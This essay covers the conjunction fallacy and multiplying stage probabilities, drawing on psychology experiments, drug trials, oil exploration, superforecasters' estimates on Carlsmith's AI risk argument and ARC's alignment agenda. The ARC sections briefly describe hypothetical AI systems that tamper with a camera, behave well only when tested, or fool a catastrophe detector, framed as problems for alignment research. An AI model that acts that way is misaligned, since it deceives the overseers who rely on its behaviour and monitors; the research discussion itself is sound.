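The error can be large when the events are unlikely. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop on black. The correct answers were 12.5%, 1.6% and 0.2%, and he used several combinations of spinners for each. Fewer than half of the participants consistently judged that all three arrows were no more likely to stop on black than the least likely one alone, and the group greatly overestimated the chance. Even those who followed this rule tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

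*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) contains the best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy. It describes an invented woman named Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% said Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a version that asked for ratings, 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the same mistake. Practising physicians also made it in their own field, ranking an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone in an average of 91% of cases.

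The study closest to research planning involved 115 participants at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, though both events can't be more probable than the suspension. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension. A research proposal that explains how each result will lead to the next may seem more likely to succeed for the same reason, even though each added step is another chance to fail.

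People don't make this mistake about every combination. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that people commit the conjunction fallacy in 80% or more of judgements about some events but very rarely about others. Tversky and Kahneman found that participants judged it unlikely that a man was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby. Being a bank teller conflicts only mildly with being a feminist, and most participants overlooked that conflict. An estimator is therefore more likely to notice when two solutions contradict each other outright than when one makes the other somewhat harder.

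### Judging a chain and multiplying its parts

These experiments mostly don't contradict the claim that stage-by-stage estimates come out too low, because participants judged the whole chain by intuition instead of giving each stage a probability and multiplying. Intuition goes wrong mainly in combining the stages. Multiplying avoids that error, but the probabilities may be too close to 50% or may not take into account that the earlier stages succeeded.

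In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) directly tested how people combine probabilities. In their first experiment, 29 students watched marbles being drawn from coloured boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind from one box and of drawing particular kinds from two boxes. After more practice, the students ranked the pairs more accurately, but they still overestimated the pairs' probabilities by 17 percentage points on average, down from 18.

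Most students seemed to average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. The model that Nilsson and colleagues used puts 80% of the weight on the lower figure. For chances of 50% and 80%, it predicts an answer of 56%, while the correct figure is 40%. In their second experiment, with 41 students, half could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. They overestimated the pairs by 8 points on average, against 20 for those who relied on memory. Seeing the numbers apparently made it easier to multiply, though the averaging model still fitted about half of this group at least as well as multiplying did.

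Beyth-Marom (1981) concluded in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* that people use different strategies in different situations, and that all of these strategies lead to overestimation.

The same person could both overestimate and underestimate a research agenda's chance of success. Suppose the agenda has five components, each with a correct conditional probability of 85%, so the joint probability is 44%. Averaging the components would give 85%, while assigning each a cautious 65% and multiplying would give 12%. The experiments with marbles and spinners can't show how often people make the second error, because the events were independent and participants could observe the probabilities. They didn't have to work out how one success should change their estimate for the next.

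Multiplying can still give too high a figure when people intuitively overestimate the components, each of which usually has several steps of its own. To show that the signs of deception are sound, researchers might have to build realistic test cases, detect the signs in them and rule out other explanations. If these steps have conditional probabilities of 70% each, the component has a 34% chance. An estimator who never listed the steps might judge it at 60%. Making the same mistake for all five components gives an overall estimate of 7.8% instead of 0.5%. Listing more steps helps here, although it can make the estimate too low in other cases. Studies of planning give some support for listing steps, since people tend to allow more time for a task when they add up estimates for its parts than when they estimate it as a whole.

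Multiplying the components' probabilities, rather than averaging them, already corrects for the conjunction fallacy. An estimator shouldn't also lower each probability because chains of events are less likely than they seem, since that would correct for the same error twice.

### Errors that affect every component

Some critics of AI risk estimates accept that errors in the stages may be correlated, but argue that this could make the product too high as easily as too low. A serious obstacle to powerful AI, for example, would lower the chances of several stages at once. If an estimator gave each of six stages twice its correct probability, the product would be 64 times too high.

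Such an obstacle can make the product too high or too low, depending on whether the estimator has already allowed for it. In the example with explainable networks, the product was far too low for an estimator who had allowed for the obstacle, but about double the correct figure for one who had assumed that networks are explainable. An overlooked fact can therefore make the product too high even when the components are positively correlated.

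An estimator who doesn't know which way the errors go should not assume that they cancel out. If five components are each estimated at 60%, but the true figures are equally likely to be all 50% or all 70%, the critics are right that the product of the estimates, 7.8%, is as likely to be too high as too low. But a funder who cares about the expected benefit should use the average of the two possible joint probabilities, which is 10%, and the same applies to any weak shared cause of that size.

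The product can be too high by a larger factor than it can be too low. Raising all five components from 60% to certainty would multiply the 7.8% by about 13, and that is the largest possible upward correction. There is no limit on the factor by which it could be too high, because one nearly impossible component makes the whole agenda nearly impossible. Some research problems may have a one in a thousand chance of being solved in time. An estimator who thinks any figure below 20% sounds unreasonable will never give such a problem its correct probability, and the product will be far too high however carefully they judge the other four components.

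The evidence on planning suggests asking who supplied the numbers. Researchers who estimate the components of their own agenda are likely to be too optimistic about all of them, so the product may be too high even after allowing for shared causes. A sceptical outsider who gives cautious figures is more likely to make the product too low, unless the list of components leaves out something important.

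## Stage-by-stage estimates compared with outcomes and direct estimates

Researchers could measure whether the product of stage probabilities is usually too low or too high, but the answer depends on what they compare it with. Comparing it with outcomes tests its accuracy, while comparing it with a direct estimate from the same people tests only whether their beliefs are consistent. Suppose a forecaster's stage probabilities multiply to 10% for each of 100 projects, but the forecaster directly estimates 30% for each. These estimates are inconsistent. If 11 of the projects then succeed, the product was nearly right and the direct estimate was much too high.

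Testing stage-by-stage estimates against outcomes requires many similar projects that went through the same stages and have recorded results. New medicines and oil wells come closest to meeting these conditions.

### Clinical trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 tests it on larger groups and against existing treatments. Analysts usually estimate the chance of approval by multiplying together the shares of drugs that pass each phase.

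Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, compared this method with a count of whole programmes. They used records of 185,994 trials from 2000 to 2015 and counted each pairing of a drug and a disease as one programme. For company-sponsored trials, multiplying the phase rates gave a 6.9% chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval, while following each programme from beginning to end gave 13.8%.

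The factor-of-two difference comes from missing records, not from anyone's judgement, so it isn't good evidence for the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1, 50 go on to Phase 2, 25 to Phase 3 and 15 to approval, but the database has no Phase 2 record for 10 of the 25 drugs that reached Phase 3.

| Step | Complete records | Ten Phase 2 records missing |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 50 of 100, or 50% | 40 of 100, or 40% |
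| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 25 of 50, or 50% | 15 of 40, or 37.5% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 15 of 25, or 60% | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Product | 15% | 9% |

With complete records, the product of the phase success rates must equal the overall success rate, because the intermediate counts cancel: 50/100 × 25/50 × 15/25 = 15/100. This is the chain rule applied to counts, and it holds however strongly success in one phase depends on success in another. The ten drugs with missing records count as failures in Phase 1 and are left out of Phase 2, although they passed both.

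Wong and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming that any drug seen in Phase 3 must have passed Phase 2. This is probably a fair approximation, since drugs that skip Phase 2 tend to have strong Phase 1 results. But it fills gaps only for drugs that appear in a later phase. If failed drugs are more likely than successful ones to leave no record at all, 13.8% is somewhat too high. *Corrigendum* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) replaced some Phase 2 and Phase 3 rates that a spreadsheet problem had garbled, but listed no error in the two overall figures.

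Multiplying phase rates can also overestimate the overall success rate. In *Part 1*, an article on cancer drugs with data up to 2018, Wong, Siah and Lo report that 65.0% of programmes passed Phase 1, 38.0% passed Phase 2 and 24.1% passed Phase 3. These rates multiply to 6.0%, but only 3.3% of programmes got from Phase 1 to approval. They warn that phase rates found by following programmes don't multiply to the overall rate. One reason is that a drug still in Phase 2 counts as a Phase 1 success but is left out of the overall rate until its outcome is known.

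More recent industry figures are lower. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) gives drugs entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval, down from 7.9% three years earlier, based on 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, from Citeline's parent company Norstella, gives the separate rates as 47% for Phase 1, 28% for Phase 2, 55% for Phase 3 and 92% for the regulator's decision. These multiply to 6.7%, so the overall figure appears to be a product of the stage rates and can't be used as an outcome to check such products against. Missing records may also have lowered it.

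The 6.7% figure also mixes the rates of different generations of drugs. More than 75% of drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% do now, and a drug that reached Phase 3 recently may have passed Phase 1 years ago. Norstella attributes part of the fall to early biological measurements, which let companies drop weak drugs sooner. If so, the surviving drugs should do better in later phases, and multiplying today's low Phase 1 rate by an older generation's later rates underestimates their chance of success. A funder that began ending weak research projects earlier would get the same underestimate from its own records.

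### Genetic evidence as a measured shared cause

Drug trials are also a rare case in which researchers have measured the strength of a shared cause. Most drugs act on a protein. If people with an unusual version of the gene for that protein are more or less likely to get a disease, the protein probably plays some part in the disease, and a drug that acts on the protein is more likely to work.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched genetic evidence with 29,476 pairings of a drug's target and a disease. Among pairings that entered trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it. In most fields of medicine, the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, where trials test whether a drug works, and smallest in Phase 1.

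Other analyses found associations in the same direction. For genes in which a variant probably causes disease, *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* gives ratios of 1.20 for Phase 1, 1.26 for Phase 2, 2.07 for Phase 3 and 2.84 for approval. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials stopped early were less likely to have genetic support.

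For most of these drugs, scientists discovered the genetic evidence only afterwards, so the developers didn't know which of their programmes had this advantage. A drug's success in Phase 2 was therefore a reason to expect success in Phase 3, which made the two stages correlated in the developers' beliefs. The late discovery also limits what we can conclude from the 2.6. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that earlier studies of this kind look back at finished programmes, so it remains unclear how much success rates would rise if companies chose drugs on genetic grounds.

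A shared cause can be very useful for choosing between drugs and still make little difference to an estimate made by multiplying the phases. Suppose drugs without genetic support have chances of 50%, 30% and 55% in the three phases, which multiply to 8.3%, while drugs with support have 55%, 45% and 88%, which multiply to 21.8%. These phase rates are invented, but the ratio between the two results, 2.6, matches the data. Minikel and colleagues found support for 4.8% of the pairings now in trials. If 5% of drugs have support, 8.9% of all drugs succeed, and multiplying the average chance for each phase across all drugs gives 8.8%. If half had support, the two figures would be 15.0% and 14.1%.

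The effect is much smaller than in the example with explainable networks, where the shared cause tripled the chance of every component and so multiplied the chance of all five together by 243. Genetic support affects only three phases, and the first hardly at all. It is also the one shared cause that researchers can look up in a database, and there may be stronger ones that nobody has measured.

### Oil and gas wells

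When oil companies consider drilling, they estimate the chance that deep rock produced oil or gas, that the oil or gas moved into porous rock, and that something trapped it there. Geologists give each factor a probability and multiply the probabilities. According to AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, most experienced evaluators agree that this works better than estimating the overall chance directly, assuming the factors are independent. Their agreement is informed opinion and doesn't measure how accurate either method is.

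Geologists' rough rule for factors that depend on one another is to use the lowest probability in the group. If the source rock has an 80% chance of being plentiful enough, a 60% chance of yielding the right fluid and a 90% chance of being mature, the rule gives a 60% chance that it meets all three conditions, while multiplying gives 43%. Geologists can apply the rule without knowing how the factors are related, but 60% is the upper limit on the joint probability, and is correct only if the other two conditions always hold when the least likely one does. The right answer usually lies between the two figures.

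Separate estimates also leave room for wishful thinking. *Lookup Tables for Estimation of the Probability of Geological Success* reports that in many companies they depend on the geologists' education, motivation and salesmanship, and that different teams estimate inconsistently. Sasol Petroleum International therefore introduced tables that assign a probability to each of six geological factors based on the available data. Similar tables would restrain optimistic proponents of a research agenda, but creating them would require data from many finished agendas.

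Milkov (2019), a set of slides on luck in oil exploration, shows that the success rate of exploration wells off Norway rose from about 20% to between 40% and 50% over 50 years. Wells drilled at random would have succeeded 1.3% of the time, so geologists evidently know a great deal about where to drill. But to tell whether the probabilities they got by multiplying stage estimates were too high or too low, we would need to compare the success rate with the predictions for the same wells.

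Even a forecast that matches the success rate may be right by accident. Milkov quotes Albino Quadrelli of the Italian oil company AGIP as saying that 74% of about 200 successful wells drilled between 2004 and 2006 succeeded by chance, because what the wells found differed greatly from the predictions. A geologist may be far too optimistic about the source rock and far too pessimistic about the trap, and still get the overall probability about right. Testing whether stage probabilities are sound therefore requires checking the stages as well as the overall estimate.

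Testing forecasts against outcomes takes many wells. A simulation in SPE Norway, a publication of Norway's petroleum engineers, used a forecaster whose stated chances were exactly right. Its predictions and the results disagreed badly over the first ten attempts and began to converge only around the hundredth. An analysis of 3,258 exploration wells from 2008 to 2017 attributed 39% of the variation in companies' geological success rates to luck and the rest to skill. In frontier areas, where few people had drilled before, it attributed all of the variation to luck. Alignment research is closer to the frontier case, and a research group's one success or failure is very weak evidence about whether its initial probabilities were right.

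### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Nobody can yet compare estimates of AI catastrophe with outcomes, so the product of the stage estimates can only be compared with a direct estimate. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, to estimate probabilities for the six premises of Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. They worked alone at first, then discussed the questions on a shared platform. The table shows the medians after the final round in May 2023.

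| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Superforecasters' median | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive dangerous ones | 58% | 42% |
| Some deployed systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 0.5% |
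| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of the stage estimates. A critic of stage-by-stage estimates could see this as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, with each forecaster's stage estimates multiplying to a lower probability than the forecaster believed.

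The 0.2%, however, may not be anyone's estimate, because the median for each premise can come from a different person. Suppose three forecasters judge two stages. The first gives them 90% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each stage is 10%, and the medians multiply to 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so their median is 9%. The group's estimates look inconsistent by a factor of nine, even though each forecaster multiplied correctly.

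The earlier reviews of Carlsmith's report show that the error can also go in the opposite direction. Nine of the reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises, and their answers can be combined in several reasonable ways.

| Way of combining the nine reviewers' figures | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the median for each premise, then multiply | 9.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's figures, then find the median | 3.5% |
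| Find the average for each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's figures, then find the average | 11.2% |

Multiplying the reviewers' median stage estimates gives nearly three times the median of their individual products. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives a fifth of their median direct estimate. A gap in either direction can therefore arise without anyone making a mistake. The proper test is to multiply each superforecaster's own six stage estimates and compare the result with that person's overall estimate. Anyone could try this for the first round, because Good Judgment's public spreadsheet has the individual answers.

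Rounding could also explain part of the gap. A forecaster who thinks the chance is a fraction of a percent may write 1%. Carlsmith points out that the last premise is partly an ethical question, and some forecasters may have judged it differently when they considered the argument as a whole.

In answer to a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because these questions cover a much longer period and define the AI systems differently. But Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to explain why the same group put 80% on his kind of system and 40% on the other.

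In its survey, Good Judgment also warned the superforecasters that a list of premises might push their answers down, and asked whether the product of their figures was significantly higher or lower than what they would have estimated directly. The answers would be better evidence than the medians, since each forecaster was comparing two of their own estimates. Carlsmith published the question and the forecasters' figures, but no tally of the answers to this question.

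The nine reviewers' overall estimates are a partial substitute for direct estimates. For eight of them, the overall estimate matches the product of their stage estimates, apart from rounding. Most of them probably calculated it by multiplying, so the match doesn't show that their direct judgement would have agreed. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. The probabilities he gave the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review, so he may have chosen a higher overall estimate because he already distrusted multiplying stage estimates.

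### Correlation between reviewers

The reviewers' figures also produced the correlations described earlier, in which 13 of the 15 pairs of premises were positively correlated. The last two rows of the table above show the effect. Averaging the reviewers' products gives 11.2%, twice the 5.6% from averaging each premise first, because a worried reviewer's high figures are multiplied together into one large product. Anyone who asks several experts about a research agenda should have each expert estimate the whole conjunction before averaging, because averaging the components first discards the correlation.

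The evidence for the correlation is weaker than 13 out of 15 suggests. The LessWrong post that reported it gives a 0.4% chance of two or fewer negative signs if each sign were a fair coin toss, but the signs are not independent, as already mentioned. Its writer also pointed out that a result chance would rarely produce is not necessarily unlikely to be due to chance, and wondered whether the calculation would have gone into the post had it pointed the other way.

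The way the post handled the data probably also made the correlations more positive. In his original review, Soares gave a single estimate of 95% for the second and third premises together and another of 95% for the last three. The post divided each estimate evenly among its premises, which put him at 97% or 98% on all five. With so few reviewers, one person who is near the top on every premise raises every correlation between premises. Soares may well have chosen high figures for each premise, as he did later, but the even split removed any differences there would have been between them.

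### Experiments on breaking an estimate into parts

Most experiments on whether breaking up an estimate helps have used quantities instead of probabilities. In 1994 the forecasting researchers Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported that estimating the factors of a quantity and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For other quantities, it often made the estimates less accurate.

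An agenda with an unknown and perhaps very small chance of success resembles the cases in which the method helped. But errors in the factors of a quantity can cancel, because someone may overestimate the number of households in a country and underestimate how much each one buys. If three factors are 20% too high and two are too low by the same ratio, the product is only 20% too high. If all five are too high, it is about 150% too high. Errors in stage probabilities are more likely to be in the same direction, because a cautious estimator may pull them all towards 50% or a proponent may be optimistic about every one.

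Language models make it easier to test whether forecasts are consistent, since researchers can ask a model each question without showing it its earlier answers. In 2024 a team led by Daniel Paleka asked models for forecasts that should fit together, such as the chance of one event, the chance of a second given the first, and the chance of both. The team measured inconsistency by how much a trader could earn by betting against the contradictory forecasts. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately.

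Checking for consistency doesn't show whether to trust the product of the stage estimates or the direct estimate when the two differ, because a model can be consistent and still wrong. Someone can also make the two forecasts agree by adjusting whichever is easier to change. For an agenda that succeeds only if every stage does, an inconsistency is most useful as a sign that at least one figure needs more thought.

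### Missing records for research agendas

No dataset appears to compare stage-by-stage estimates for conjunctive alignment agendas with their eventual results. Few of these agendas, which need every component to succeed, have existed for long, and researchers who abandon one seldom say publicly which component failed. Researchers also revise the list of components as they learn, so the final components may not be the ones originally estimated.

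Even if someone compiled a collection of outcomes, it might not help much. Suppose ten agendas like the invented one have all failed. If each had an independent 7.8% chance of success, the chance of ten failures was 45%. If each had an independent 29.6% chance, it was 3%, so the failures would strongly favour the lower estimate. But the 29.6% came from supposing that everything depends on whether networks are explainable, which would affect all ten agendas at once. In that case, the chance that all ten fail is 49%, and the failures barely distinguish between the two estimates.

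Records of which components succeeded would distinguish the two explanations. Among the 50 components of ten failed agendas, we would expect about 28 successes if the components were independent and each had a 60% chance of success, but only about 15 if the agendas had failed because networks weren't explainable.

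## How researchers and funders score multi-part alignment agendas

Researchers and funders have to judge alignment agendas by argument because there is no record of finished agendas to learn from. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is an unusually well-documented case. Its staff, a former employee and outside critics have all written about which parts of its plan must work, and some have estimated the probability that the whole plan will succeed.

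ARC hopes to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, in a form that a computer can use even if no person could follow it. This would help when behaviour alone is misleading. For example, a network might predict that a camera will show a smiling face either because a person will be standing there, which is the good outcome, or because someone will tamper with the camera.

### Three challenges

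ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from late 2022, divides the plan into three challenges. Researchers must define exactly what an explanation is, find explanations specific enough to distinguish the person from the tampering, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens for the reason an explanation gives. ARC thought all three were very difficult, but it had some intuition about why the definition and the check should be possible, and expected significant progress on both within six months. It had no such intuition about finding the explanations, which it considered the main technical risk.

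If success requires all three parts, the agenda can't be more likely to succeed than the search for explanations. But ARC expected substantial benefits even if the search failed in general and the rest worked, which it admitted was "a big if". It would still have methods that find some explanations in practice, and a precise goal against which other researchers could measure their progress in understanding networks. ARC expected complete solutions to alignment to provide only a minority of the benefit from its work. Multiplying the three probabilities would therefore estimate the chance of a complete solution but leave out most of the expected value.

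ARC also named a likely shared cause. Its plan assumes that people can efficiently find explanations that separate good actions from ones that only look good on camera. A more basic assumption is that people can efficiently train a detector that separates them at all. If that is false, even perfect examples of both kinds wouldn't be enough to train one, and many other alignment agendas would be in trouble too. If it is true, ARC thought the reason would more likely than not also show that people can find these explanations efficiently. An estimator who learned that such detectors are feasible should therefore raise the probability for ARC's hardest component.

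Despite the risk, ARC planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its research on the search for explanations. It is hard to learn whether explanations can be found before anyone has defined them, so early work on the search would have yielded little information. The plan therefore seems consistent with Steinhardt's rule of starting with the most informative part.

### Arrows that mean "all" or "any"

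Jacob Hilton, who helps lead ARC, made a diagram of its research that the organization published in 2024. The goal at the top is to design AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The two problems below it are keeping a system aligned in situations unlike its training and getting it to report honestly what it has worked out. Explanations of network behaviour are at the bottom, and they might help with these problems in two main ways. Researchers could use them to estimate the probability of a rare, disastrous output, or to notice when a network produces a normal-looking output by an abnormal mechanism.

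An arrow in the diagram means that solving one problem should help solve another. According to a footnote, subproblems sometimes combine "conjunctively", so researchers must solve all of them, and sometimes "disjunctively", so solving any one is enough. Anyone estimating a probability from the diagram has to decide which applies at each arrow.

Whether an agenda needs one or both of its intended uses to work can matter more than the component probabilities. Suppose that defining explanations and finding them each have a 60% chance, and that each of the two uses then has an independent 30% chance of working. The agenda has an 18.4% chance of success if either use is enough, and a 3.2% chance if it needs both. ARC's researchers hoped to achieve both but would have settled for one, so the higher figure is closer to their plan.

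The post accompanying the diagram lists seven further subproblems. The list isn't a set of requirements, so multiplying a 60% chance for each, which gives 2.8%, would not be a sound estimate of the chance of success. One entry, for instance, is a way of working, in which researchers write down properties that explanations should have and check whether any definition satisfies them.

Another entry, capacity allocation, looked essential in 2024 but was no longer in the plan by 2026. ARC had assumed that explaining everything a network does would be too hard, so it needed a rule for concentrating on behaviour that could be catastrophic. Paul Christiano, who set ARC's theoretical direction and returned to run it in 2026, now thinks that one explanation about as large as the network itself could cover all of its structure. Removing capacity allocation from the list would raise the product from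 2.8% to 4.7%, but it would be a mistake to do this without reconsidering the other figures, because the remaining plan is more ambitious.

One critic accepted the upper part of the diagram but objected that everything in it depends on the lowest point, explanations. The critic thought explanations could be worth studying without being the foundation of a solution to alignment, and saw little evidence that ARC's particular mathematical approach, which builds on ideas about statistical independence, was the right foundation. Hilton replied by ranking four versions of the approach from loosest to most specific. He was comfortable defending the loosest and thought the most specific was probably too narrow. The probability for "explanations" therefore depends on which version the estimator has in mind, and an estimator shouldn't multiply a high figure for the loose version by factors that assume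 the narrow one.

### A former researcher's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he came to doubt the plan. In spring 2025, with ARC's support, he published a long account of the obstacles. His central worry was what ARC calls empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training data, and nothing inside the network explains this further. But an explanation that can take some facts as given might also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever anyone tests it" without explaining why, and so could miss deception.

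Several other obstacles come from the same difficulty:

- A search for explanations could waste its effort on connections that the network itself never made. A network may use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity, and the search might rediscover Newton's theory instead of looking for deception.
- A system that runs code or searches the internet owes part of its success to things outside the network, which an analysis of the network can't fully explain.
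- People often explain events by someone's competence and goals, as when they expect a shop to have food because its staff know their jobs. The same kind of explanation would cover a system that guards a diamond and one that fakes the camera picture, since both competently make the camera show a diamond.

Matolcsi also doubted that abnormal mechanisms could be detected reliably, since the detector might raise a false alarm if a thief used an unfamiliar technology and the system defended the diamond in an unfamiliar way. He questioned ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation. Mathematicians expect the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about certain grids of plus and minus ones, to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason why it would be.

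Someone who treated this account as eight independent stages, each with a 60% chance of success, would get an overall chance of 1.7%. But Matolcsi wrote that ARC often responded to the hardest questions by promising to deal with them once it had solved empirical regularities. If so, the obstacles share a cause, and the chance of overcoming all of them may be close to the chance of solving empirical regularities, which could be much higher or lower than 1.7%.

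Matolcsi estimated the ambitious plan's chance of success directly, at about 0%, rather than multiplying probabilities for its parts. He reported that ARC's researchers usually gave it 10–20%. He knew his figure might sound overconfident, but explained that the stakes were so large that if he raised it only from fear of overconfidence, he would have to go back to working at ARC. This is a reason to be careful about acting on small probabilities, but it isn't evidence about whether the plan will work. His "about 0%" could also mean 0.1% or 2%, a twentyfold difference in expected benefit.

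He was more hopeful about by-products. He thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce some useful practical technique even if the full plan failed, though that technique would not solve the whole problem.

### Hilton's smaller goal

Hilton answered that, in his personal view, the best case for ARC's research rested on an intermediate goal, between completing the full plan and producing a useful by-product by luck. That goal was a formal framework for explanations, developed well enough that researchers could convincingly apply it to neural networks. He thought such a framework would quite likely be useful for something, and that estimating rare outputs and detecting abnormal mechanisms were mainly ways of testing and refining it.

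A smaller goal should be more probable because it needs fewer components, but how much more depends on which components it drops. Suppose a plan has four components at 80%, 80%, 80% and 15%, each conditional on the ones before it, so the joint probability is 7.7%. Dropping two of the 80% components raises it to 12%, while dropping only the 15% one raises it to 51%.

Matolcsi replied that the smaller goal still needed a solution for empirical regularities, which he considered the hardest component. Hilton came to agree that no realistic application to alignment could avoid them, because any realistic model learns from real data. The only exception his team found was a calculation in which both the inputs and the catastrophe have exact mathematical definitions, and he didn't find it compelling. Hilton disagreed about how hard the problem was. He expected it to become more concrete once ARC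 had a working notion of explanation, but he moved towards Matolcsi's view that ARC should study both at once.

Christiano has since proposed an answer to the worry about deception, which is to learn facts about the data separately, in the simplest available form, and then explain the network's computations taking those facts as given. This method could take as given the simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that a particular network always behaves nicely, because that claim is about as complicated as the network itself. ARC hasn't yet tested this, and Christiano wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first.

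### Outperforming random sampling

In 2025, ARC reorganized its work around a narrower target. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a developer with a detector that judges whether an AI system's output is catastrophic. The developer trains the system to make catastrophes rarer while searching for situations that make them more common. This requires knowing how often catastrophes happen. If they happen only once in a trillion random inputs, running the system and counting them is impractical, so ARC wants to calculate the rate from the network's structure instead.

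The post illustrates this with a calculation familiar from research agendas. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each has a one in a million chance, and the structure of the system shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. If the conditions instead depended on one rare trigger, the chance of a catastrophe could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the product, so the method needs good evidence that the conditions are independent.

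ARC's first solved problem also concerns a conjunction. The task is to estimate the probability that a random point on a sphere lies on a chosen side of each of several random planes through the centre. The point has a 50% chance of meeting each condition, but its chance of meeting all of them depends on the angles between the planes. ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time and keeps an approximate description of the region that meets all the conditions so far, much as the chain rule adds one component at a time.

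ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be a method that takes the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure, and estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. With n samples, the conjecture requires:

average squared error ≤ (average variance of the output) / n

The right-hand side is the error that n random samples would give. The first average is over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because for a single question the explanation could contain the answer. The method must also work by deduction, without assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. A more useful version of the conjecture adds that a computer can find the explanation during training without taking much longer than the training itself.

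By the end of 2025, ARC had solved the problem involving planes and several like it, and believed it had an algorithm for simple layered networks with random weights. It had partial results for a very wide two-layer network in which only the second layer learns, but had not extended the method to deeper trained networks. The post mostly sets aside the separate problem that a clever enough system might fool the detector.

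This target makes the agenda easier to score because anyone can check whether an algorithm beats sampling on a given problem, whereas nobody could say when ARC had understood a network "well enough". Estimating the agenda's chance of success still requires two conditional probabilities that the early results don't provide: the chance that success with random weights carries over to trained networks, and the chance that a method for trained networks would then make AI systems safer.

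### Required links in 2026

In a 2026 update from ARC, one of its researchers lists four ingredients the plan needs and one that is optional. He speaks for himself rather than for ARC.

| Ingredient | State in 2026, according to the researcher |
|---|---|
| Estimates of a network's behaviour without sampling | An algorithm beats sampling for layered networks with random weights |
| Ways to identify structure as training adds it | Many "half-baked" ideas and no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
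| Methods for real-world data | Little work so far, but now a series of bounded technical questions |
| A definition of the behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part |
| Detection of good results that come about for the wrong reasons | Optional, and nobody can yet say how it would work |

The optional ingredient was a main use of explanations in the 2024 diagram, and much of Matolcsi's criticism concerned it. An estimator who had included it as a stage would now have to remove it. The researcher also suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, they could train a system towards any of the leading definitions of good behaviour. If he is right, that part of the fourth ingredient should get a high probability, conditional on the tools working, however neglected it looks on its own.

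The required ingredients also all depend on access to the training process. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be that obscure, inspecting the finished network would be useless, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. Matolcsi noted that a developer might keep building on a network it had trained years before, and ARC would have missed the start. He thought ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new one. If the developer refused, work on identifying structure would stop, along with everything that depends on it.

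### Christiano's figures

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He puts the second, that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are much better than people make its researchers' work unnecessary. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently, to make the method work on real-world data, and to produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't.

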